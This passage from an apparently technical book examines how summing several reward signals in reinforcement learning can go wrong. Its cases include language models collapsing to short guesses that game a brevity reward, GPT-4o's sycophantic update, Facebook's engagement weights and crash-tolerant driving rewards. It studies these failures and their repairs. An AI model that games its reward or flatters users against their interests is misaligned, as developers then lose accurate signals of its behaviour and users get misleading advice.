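At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference about 26.8 percent of the time, averaged over several question sets. By step 1,000, that had fallen to about 19.9 percent, even though the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding figure was about 88 percent. Verma describes step 1,302 as the point where reward and accuracy diverged. In the accompanying table, however, accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000, and the training score itself broke down at step 1,302 as responses hit the length limit. Verma also describes an agent that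 learned to search a lot, but the table shows about one query per question, which a penalty on searching would encourage.

Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the breakdown returned at step 1,416, so the limit is an unlikely cause. The result doesn't establish that the sum caused the breakdown, because reinforcement learning can become unstable for other reasons, which several later chapters of the book cover.

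The fall in accuracy is also hard to separate from measurement error. For a later version of the agent, two evaluations with 500 questions per set gave averages of about 30.8 and 23.1 percent. Verma could not explain this difference, which is larger than the seven-point fall between steps 500 and 1,000.

When Verma removed the other four parts and trained on F1 alone, the agent did worse still. It issued many redundant queries without answering more questions correctly, and its updates shrank until Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The book attributes this to rewards ceasing to distinguish between responses at different times. Once the agent has learned what it can from F1, its responses to a question tend to earn similar scores, so GRPO has little to reinforce. Grounding or the number of searches may still distinguish them. The extra rewards help only if they measure different things,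 since scores that always rise together add no information to F1.

The search penalty also gave the agent a reason to stop searching. F1 alone gave it none, because an extra search occasionally helps the final answer and seldom hurts it. In another run, which Verma counts among the completed comparisons, a plain sum of all the parts of the reward did not fail as F1 alone had, though its results declined.

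These are one practitioner's runs on a small budget, and they conflict with Li and colleagues' experiments, in which correctness alone was a reliable reward. The tasks may explain the difference, since a mathematics model writes one response and stops, while a search agent can waste effort at every turn in ways that a final-answer score does not measure. The search-agent runs are at least evidence against a general rule that fewer reward signals are safer.

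### Was the sum to blame, or was it a bad proxy?

A critic can accept all these figures and still deny that summing the signals caused the problem. Nobody wants short wrong answers, so a reward that favors them is a bad proxy, and a model trained on it will naturally produce them. On this view, the token count was accurate but was never a sound measure of anything the developer wanted. Li and colleagues also trained models on the auxiliary signals alone and mention that such a model may end up with nine-token answers, so it was possible to exploit the reward even before they added correctness.

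Much of this disagreement is about words, since the total can itself count as a measurement. Both sides can agree that the answer key and the token count were right, and that a short wrong answer received the same total as a long right one. Improving the two checks would not have helped, so the developer had to change how the reward used them. The length experiment does contradict the stronger claim that individually accurate checks will stay safe when added.

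The question is difficult partly because whether a brevity signal is sound depends on who uses the answers. A company that pays for every token would rather have a short wrong answer than a long wrong one, so brevity has some value of its own for that company, and the equal sum's only fault is the weight it gives brevity relative to correctness. A student who wants a solution to learn from is closer to the earlier developer, who saw no value in a short wrong answer, and no weighted sum can express that preference.

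Two further results suggest that the critic's diagnosis is incomplete. Li and colleagues trained a model with the lower of the two scores as its reward, so short wrong answers received no reward. The 4-billion-parameter model still collapsed to nine-token guesses, with a pass@4 of 0.219. Long right answers also received no reward under this rule, and short guesses that were right about a fifth of the time were an easy way to get some.

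The other result comes from weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. Scoring the finished 4-billion-parameter models with these weights puts them in the order that a developer who cares mainly about accuracy would choose.

| Reward | Score of the model trained on correctness only | Score of the model trained on that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

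With equal weights, the collapsed model did earn the higher reward, so the critic's explanation fits. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training also ended in nine-token guesses, but these scored well below the model trained on correctness alone, so training missed a higher-reward policy that was within reach.

The way GRPO computes advantages helps explain this. Suppose a group contains two short wrong answers and six long wrong ones. With a brevity weight of 0.1, each short answer gets a total reward of 0.1 and each long one gets 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. A weight of 0.5 or 0.9 would give the same advantages, so a small weight does not weaken the brevity signal in a group without a right answer. Such groups were common at first, since the untrained model was right in only about 5 percent of its attempts.

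Yuan and colleagues' results contain a similar case. One of their runs with changing weights ended with 51.15 for accuracy, 95.59 for format and 95.48 for length. The run with equal weights ended lower on all three, with 37.53, 94.36 and 94.18. It would therefore score lower under any weighted sum with positive weights, including the equal sum it was trained on, so training on that sum did not lead the model to the better policy that was available.

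These cases weaken the defence that a suitable number always exists, because a reward can rank policies correctly and still fail as a training signal. They also suggest that some of the harm comes from normalising rather than adding. Li and colleagues tested GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, but only with equal weights, where their theorem predicts a collapse either way. A run without the division and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would help to show how much of the harm comes from each step.

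## Combined objectives in chatbots, news feeds and driving research

Li and colleagues could change a weight and retrain the same model, but outsiders can't do this with a commercial product because companies rarely publish their weights or the separate scores. Most evidence about deployed systems therefore comes from company statements and leaked documents. Research on self-driving cars is easier to check because researchers publish their reward formulas or share them on request.

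### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious reports, including one of the model endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication.

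The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model. The April changes involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

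Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some conversations, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

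Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply to a bad business plan 0.3 higher than a flattering one. Adding a signal that favours flattery by 0.2 leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.1, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. Adding two such signals puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.1, even though the weight on the primary signal is the same.

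These figures are invented, and the real update may not have worked this way. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes but named only one new reward signal. The combination also included memory and fresher data, which can change a model's behaviour without adding anything to the reward.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* had given a different diagnosis, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback. That is a problem of measurement, because a thumbs-up records how a user feels at that moment and not whether the advice turned out well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating the update concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. These explanations could all be true, but they suggest different repairs: a better measure of users' interests, a lower weight on approval, or a reward in which approval cannot make up for a loss of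 candour.

OpenAI replaced the update with a model from late March, whose gains in mathematics, science and coding it wanted to keep. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it could not have caused the earlier sycophancy. However, OpenAI's first account describes such ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so the March version may have learned from them in some other way.

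### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving a new version to a small share of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

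According to OpenAI's description, the A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The model had just been trained on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in the tests. OpenAI later wrote that the tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem in enough detail.

Before each release, experienced staff also talk to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls a vibe check. Some of them said HH's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The company released the model anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called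 this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the March version, which took about 24 hours.

These events only partly support the claim that people miss a harmful trade-off because they watch a combined score. OpenAI looked at many separate results and at its testers' opinions. But none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so plotting every existing score separately would not have revealed the problem directly.

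Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavioural problems block a launch, and give expert testers' judgements more influence. It also said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

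OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and does not appear to have since published an ablation, a set of training runs that each leave out one change to show its effect. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the thumbs signal alone would have caused the same behaviour, or whether giving that signal less weight would have prevented it.

The conflict between approval and candour continued after the March version returned. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, records that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users and promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality more like GPT-4o's. In October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an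 accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

### A faulty signal in later models

Training models to adopt personalities that users could choose from led the models to start mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

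The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4. A personality called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of other responses. Investigators then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

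The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting, although that reward applied only within it. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, in which a model carries behaviour learned in one setting into others. Using the model's own outputs in later training can strengthen the effect. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor because its training had started before anyone found the cause. To fix this, OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

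This case supports the view that faulty measurement is the cause. A signal meant to reward a playful style also rewarded a verbal habit, and the audit found the fault by looking at that signal alone. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a gain on the Nerdy reward had to outweigh a loss on another signal. Mentions of goblins may not have affected the other signals. The case also shows that a company can trace an unwanted behaviour to a single reward, which OpenAI did not do in its public account of the GPT-4o update.

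### Facebook's points for engagement

Facebook's News Feed is an older example, and leaked documents reveal some of its weights. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the company was also worried about a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

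Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth one point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) explains that the feed's algorithm added many factors into one score for each post and sorted the posts in each user's feed by that score.

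Facebook adjusted these weights partly in response to surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries, according to a report carried by the broadcaster KEYT. Respondents said what kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Commercial aims also affected the weights. According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook tended to set very high weights on new features that it wanted people to use.

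Publishers and political parties adapted to the score, as did the algorithm. In late 2018, the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed article, about things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have scored as much as 480,000 likes before any multiplier. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative.

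Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions. Hagey and Horwitz quote internal memos reporting that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. The company still had reasons to keep the formula, since tests that August showed it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions and said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

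The weight on the "angry" emoji became the best-known part of the formula and perhaps got more attention than it deserved. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singled out anger when the same weight applied to all five new reactions. The figures support this objection, since a 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions a week and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have been worth about 3 percent as much as the likes. They could still matter for particular posts, because Facebook's data scientists found them much more often on misinformation and low-quality news.

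Facebook cut the weight of all the reactions from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The weight on anger had apparently done harm without producing the engagement meant to justify it.

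This is the closest any of the deployed systems comes to an ablation, but Facebook changed other signals in the same period. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments. The result also fits the measurement explanation. Facebook counted angry clicks accurately, but a click could mean outrage at an injustice or dislike of the post. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the emoji to show dislike, although this made Facebook show them similar posts more often.

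A less famous discovery is stronger evidence against how Facebook combined its signals. Facebook's systems could halve the score of a post they classified as harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts could reach a billion. Halving such a score leaves 500 million, so the post stays at the top of the feed. The system could correctly identify a harmful post and still fail to demote it, because the penalty was only a proportion of an unlimited score. Vamplew and colleagues' pebble-collecting agent has the same problem with any finite penalty for harm.

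Facebook's researchers had reduced false content about politics and health by removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Hagey and Horwitz report that when a team proposed extending the change to other topics in 2020, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but would not launch it if it materially lowered meaningful social interactions, the company's combined measure. Once the company had adopted that measure as a goal, proposals to reduce harm had to avoid lowering it.

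### What a driving reward implies about crashes

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculated how published reward functions implicitly trade off one outcome against another. It reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and analysed ten in detail. Most of the ten reward functions were sums of attributes such as speed, progress, lane position and collisions.

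Their method compares the total reward in three cases: the car drives well until it crashes halfway, it stays parked, or it reaches the destination. This doesn't require training a car. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip that is certain to end in a crash. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

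One of the seven, from a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues, gave a car 5 points for every tenth of a second at 5 metres per second and deducted 0.1 for every tenth of a second that passed. It also deducted 10 points for a collision, about what the car earned in a fifth of a second of driving, and 1 for leaving the lane. On a 125-metre route, a car that leaves its lane and crashes halfway earns 612.5 points in 12.5 seconds and loses 11, so it ends with 601.5. A parked car loses 50 points by the time limit. A safe trip earns the most, at 1,225 points, but a car that can't drive safely still scores higher by driving and crashing than by staying parked.

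The other two rewards ranked the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. By the continuity axiom, some gamble between a successful trip and a crash is exactly as good as staying parked. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the probability of success in that gamble, then

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Knox and colleagues applied this to a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing an intersection. The car lost 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit.

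| Trip | Time penalty | Other reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Success | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |

Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked whenever the car crashes on fewer than about one attempt in six. Knox and colleagues convert this rate to about 0.11 kilometres per collision, because the car completes about five 20-metre crossings for each crash, plus half of the crossing that ends in the crash. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than they roughly estimated for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

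Nobody could read this tolerance for risk directly from the weights, which make a collision look ten times as important as a success. The tolerance also depends on the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the view was blocked. With that limit and the other figures unchanged, a parked car loses 3 points, p falls to 0.65, and the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on a third of its attempts. Under the original 20-second limit, the collision penalty would have to be about 18,000 instead of 10 for the reward to favour driving only when the car crashes no more than once in 10,000 crossings.

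A researcher might choose a lower penalty because a policy that has just started learning crashes often, and a heavy penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to the proper level as the driving improves.

Their calculations show which behaviour scores highest under the rewards, not what trained cars did. They found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour the papers reported, perhaps because researchers had already adjusted their rewards to remove them. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned their weights or attributes by trial and error until they were satisfied with the results. A reward tuned this way may work in the simulator and fail elsewhere.

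Knox and colleagues accept some trades between attributes. If fuel cost and collisions both matter to people and are weighted correctly, it is an improvement to lose on one and gain more on the other. They are more critical of rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, because a car can collect these while driving worse overall. At least 13 of the 19 papers included such rewards. Knox and colleagues also warn that adding rewards together may be wrong when success requires several things at once, such as reaching the destination without a collision.

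They discuss several alternatives to setting the weights by hand. A designer could express every outcome in money. The United States Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if a completed trip were worth $20 (an invented figure), preventing one expected death would be worth 580,000 trips. A passenger's fear is harder to price than a fine or a repair. A designer could also learn the reward from human driving or from people's preferences between trips, or train a set of policies and choose the weights afterwards. It is unclear how far any of these methods has since replaced hand-set weights in driving research.

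### How directly each case implicates the sum

Better measurement would not have prevented the failure of the intersection reward. Even if the simulator detected every collision, one crash in six attempts would still be acceptable under the reward. Raising the collision penalty would correct this while still adding the signals together, so the example shows the danger of badly chosen weights more clearly than a danger in adding.

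Among deployed systems, Facebook's failed demotions are the most direct evidence that the combining rule was at fault, because the penalty failed even when the company had correctly identified a harmful post. Its rewards for comments and angry reactions are more ambiguous evidence, because a measure that separated friendly conversation from hostile argument might have removed much of the incentive to provoke people without changing the weights.

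The GPT-4o update is the most prominent case and the hardest to judge. OpenAI believes the update weakened its primary reward signal, which closely matches the argument against summing, but outsiders cannot test this. Better measurement of users' long-term interests might also have prevented the sycophancy. The goblins did not depend on a trade-off between signals, and OpenAI dealt with them by removing one faulty reward and the examples it had produced.

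## Can a better combining rule prevent it?

OpenAI dealt with the goblins partly by deleting a reward. Developers who want to keep all their signals can instead change the rule that combines them. Li and colleagues compared several such rules on the same two Qwen3 models, pairing correctness with either the 200-token brevity check or the flawed check that rewards negative answers. The table gives the pass@4 scores.

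| Combining rule | Brevity, 1.7 billion | Brevity, 4 billion | Negative answers, 1.7 billion | Negative answers, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Constraint on the average | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
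| Lower of the two scores | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

Only Trust-Anchored Gating, which gives credit for brevity only when the answer is right, stayed close to correctness-only training in every column. The other rules still address real faults, and separate normalisation did much better in other researchers' experiments.

### Smaller weights

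The simplest repair is to count the auxiliary channel for less but, as an earlier example showed, GRPO erases a small weight on brevity in a group without a right answer. If one response in a group of eight is short and wrong and the other seven score zero, the short answer's total is the brevity weight w and the group's mean is w/8. The standard deviation is √7 × w/8, so the short answer's advantage is

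A = (7w/8) / (√7 × w/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The weight cancels, so the advantage is 2.65 whether w is 0.1 or 0.5. (This calculation divides by eight in the standard deviation, as Li and colleagues do. The sample standard deviation used in the earlier examples gives 2.47.) If K of the n responses earn the brevity reward and the rest earn nothing, each of the K gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K), so training reinforces a rare guess more strongly than a common one.

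The weight matters again when a group also contains a right answer, because the right answer outscores a short wrong one. The protection from a small weight therefore depends on how often the model solves the problem. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight on brevity, as a fraction of the weight on correctness, in a version of their small model where no response is both right and short.

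| Success rate of the worked solution | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, starting mostly with worked solutions | GRPO, starting mostly with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none |

The largest safe brevity weight is higher for GRPO than for the undivided version on easy problems, but lower on hard ones. When the worked solution succeeded 20 percent of the time or less, training ended in guessing from either starting point, even when brevity had a thousandth of the weight of correctness. A real training set mixes easy and hard problems, so one weight is unlikely to be safe for all of them.

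The training runs are consistent with this. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected the larger model from the negative-answer shortcut but not the smaller one. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the negative-answer check for the smaller model. At every weight, nearly all its answers ended up negative, though lower weights delayed this.

Changing the weights also has weak effects in milder settings. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 4,000-token limit and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. Under GRPO, the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly reduced compliance with the limit. Yuan and colleagues weighted accuracy at 1.5 and format and length at 0.75 each, which raised accuracy from 37.53 to 45.92 percent, still well below the untrained model's 55.92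 percent.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would preserve the weights, but it brings a different risk. When Liu and colleagues tried this with equal weights in the software-calling task, the model's accuracy hardly changed, but none of its outputs had the correct format. This result is an average over five runs, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain it.

### Normalising each signal separately

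Liu and colleagues proposed a different repair in January 2026, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. Under GRPO, as noted earlier, the pairs of totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce identical advantages. GDPO avoids this by normalising each channel within the group before adding:

A_i = w1 z1,i + w2 z2,i + ... + wK zK,i

where z1,i is response i's ordinary GRPO advantage, calculated on the first channel alone. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of problems so that they do not grow with the number of channels. Before that step, a response that passes one check when its rival passes none gets +0.71, and one that passes both gets +1.41. Satisfying both channels now earns twice the reinforcement.

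GDPO also applies the weights after normalising, so normalising doesn't cancel them. In the group with one short wrong answer and seven zeros, a weight of 0.1 gives that answer an advantage of 0.1 × 2.47, or about 0.25, before the batch rescaling.

GDPO doesn't remove every tie. When three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one channel and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the two channels' advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, but with equal weights that is true only of each channel separately.

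In the software-calling task, GDPO raised the smaller of two models' average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. In mathematics, GDPO's largest gains were on AIME.

| Model | Untrained: accuracy, over limit | GRPO: accuracy, over limit | GDPO: accuracy, over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
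| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. But after GDPO training, all three were 0.4 to 6.8 points less accurate on these problems than before, so better normalisation reduced the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers but didn't eliminate it. With both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model first reached the maximum length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

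An independent test gives GDPO stronger support. Yuan and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment in which equal weights had cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 37.53 percent. With GDPO and the same weights, accuracy ended at 52.54 percent, with format at 86.20 and length at 85.83. Most of the damage therefore came from how GRPO normalised the sum, not from the equal weights.

Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from a similar method, MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues published in 2026. It also normalises each channel within the group and adds the results, but it omits the batch rescaling. Under the brevity check, both Qwen3 models still ended up giving nine-token guesses. The missing rescaling probably doesn't explain this, since rescaling doesn't change which responses in a group score higher than the others.

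The strictness of the length limit is a more plausible explanation. In Li and colleagues' small model, with groups of eight and a worked solution that succeeds 90 percent of the time, MO-GRPO favours the guess whenever the chance of being both right and short is below about 0.18. Above that, either behaviour can win if it starts with a large enough lead. A right answer seldom fits into 200 tokens but often fits into 4,000, so the two groups of researchers may have been on opposite sides of such a threshold.

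Verma also tried normalising each channel separately on the search agent and reports four failed runs. One used the five original channels. Another, with channels for the agent's search strategy, was unstable and crashed. The third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma calls the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and warns readers not to confuse it with NVIDIA's method, which has the same initials.

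Verma attributes these failures to correlation between the channels. An agent that searches well tends to ground its answers well but also to spend more on searches, so the separate advantages partly cancel. This explanation is plausible for the cost penalty, which opposes the other two channels, but less convincing for accuracy and grounding, which rise together and should reinforce each other. Because one run ended in a memory error and another in a crash, the four failures are weak evidence about the method in general.

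A more basic objection is that GDPO still adds the channels, so task success can outweigh a safety violation. Suppose task success and safety are yes-or-no channels with equal weights, and an agent attempts a task eight times. Six attempts fail safely, one fails and breaks a safety rule, and one succeeds by breaking the rule.

| Attempt | Task, safety | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with separate normalisation |
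|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds by breaking the rule | (1, 0) | +0.35 | +0.85 |
| Fails safely (six attempts) | (0, 1) | +0.35 | +0.19 |
| Fails and breaks the rule | (0, 0) | −2.47 | −1.97 |

GRPO scores the unsafe success and the safe failures the same. Normalising each channel separately ranks the unsafe success higher, because success is rarer than rule-breaking in this group and therefore counts for more. Here, a weight of about 1.3 or more on safety would rank the safe failures higher, but adding several more channels that reward success could put the unsafe success back on top.

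### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but recalculate the weights as training goes on. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), tracks each channel's average score μ, its spread σ and its latest change Δ. It turns these into three factors, here with the default settings:

S_i = softplus(5 × (average of all channels − μ_i))

V_i = 1 + σ_i / μ_i

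P_i = softplus(−5 × Δ_i)

The softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. The factors are therefore high for a channel that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. AMRP multiplies the three factors for each channel and scales the products so that the weights average 1.

At the step 40 collapse, accuracy was 0.09, while format and length averaged about 0.94. The S factor alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and format and length about 0.2 each. A correct answer that failed on format and length would then score 2.6, and a wrong answer that met both would score 0.4. Under equal weights, the wrong answer scored twice as high as the correct one.

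This change restored accuracy. Qwen3-4B finished at 60.72 percent, against 37.53 with equal weights and 55.92 before training. But compared with equal weights, format fell from 94.36 to 70.19 and length from 94.18 to 69.34, so the average of the three criteria fell from 75.35 to 66.75. AMRP is an improvement for a developer who cares mainly about right answers, but one who valued the three criteria equally would prefer the model trained with equal weights.

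The drop in format and length came mostly on hard problems. On AIME, only about 43 percent of responses kept to the format, because many hit the generation limit. Accuracy there rose to 32.0 percent, from 6.8 percent with equal weights.

AMRP also improved correctness in every other setting that Yuan and colleagues tried, including with PPO and in mathematics with GDPO, where correctness rose from 52.54 to 57.24. The Llama model's gain on the ELI5 question set looks too large to accept without a closer check. Its correctness rose from 14.8 with equal weights to 65.3 with AMRP, while the Qwen3 model's rose only from 18.0 to 23.5.

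It is also unclear which part of the formula accounts for its results. Mathematics accuracy was between 56.25 and 57.12 with any one of the three factors removed. Removing P lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, even though P should make little difference, because a change of 0.02 in a channel's average moves P only from 0.69 to 0.64. Some of these gaps may be chance differences between runs. A simpler rule that just gives more weight to low-scoring channels reached only 43.52.

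AMRP shifts weight to the lagging channel regardless of how much that channel matters. It helped in mathematics because the lagging channel was also the important one. If the model already solved nearly every problem but rarely satisfied a trivial layout preference, the same formula would shift the weight to layout. Developers can counter this by multiplying the adaptive weights by fixed priorities. Favouring accuracy two to one over each of the other channels gave a result of 60.19, about the same as without priorities. Yuan and colleagues also caution that reweighting does not validate the rewards, so a channel scored by a biased evaluator would gain influence if it lagged.

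### Constraints

Another approach is to set a minimum for the auxiliary channel and maximise the primary channel subject to that minimum. Li and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that apply constraints to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): Moskovitz and colleagues' paper on over-optimised reward models, and *Safe RLHF* by Dai and colleagues. Unlike a fixed weight, a constraint gives the model no incentive to improve the auxiliary channel beyond the minimum. For example, once enough responses are short, making more of them short adds no reward.

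No fixed reward for single responses can express a limit on an average, as the earlier example of an 80 percent accuracy requirement showed. Constrained training gets round this by changing the weight as it goes. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, the reward is

R = correctness + ν × brevity

and after each batch the multiplier ν changes by the rule

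new ν = max(0, ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − share of short responses))

The method is called Lagrangian, after the mathematical technique for optimising under constraints. The multiplier starts at 0.5 and rises while fewer than half the responses are short. If every response is short, the multiplier falls by 0.025 per batch, going from 0.5 to zero in 20 batches. The model then trains on correctness alone.

Both models still ended up giving nine-token guesses. This is better evidence for shortcut lock-in than the five-step collapse described earlier, because the models didn't return to reasoning during a 500-step run even though the brevity reward turns off soon after short responses take over. By then they had almost stopped writing worked solutions, so GRPO had few to reinforce.

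The test does not show that constraints fail in general. It set a minimum for brevity, but a developer worried about correctness might instead set a minimum for correctness and maximise brevity. A multiplier that changed more slowly or started at zero might also have prevented the early shift to guessing. Limiting an average has a different weakness when applied to safety. Requiring 99 percent of responses to be safe would allow one catastrophic response in a hundred, unless the safety score distinguished a catastrophe from a minor lapse.

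### Credit only for right answers

A gate gives credit on other channels only if a chosen channel is satisfied. Liu and colleagues used one alongside GDPO, replacing the length score with a version that gives 1 only if the response is both correct and within the length limit. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, compared with 55.4 percent before training. The share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, but remained below the 85.6 percent measured before training.

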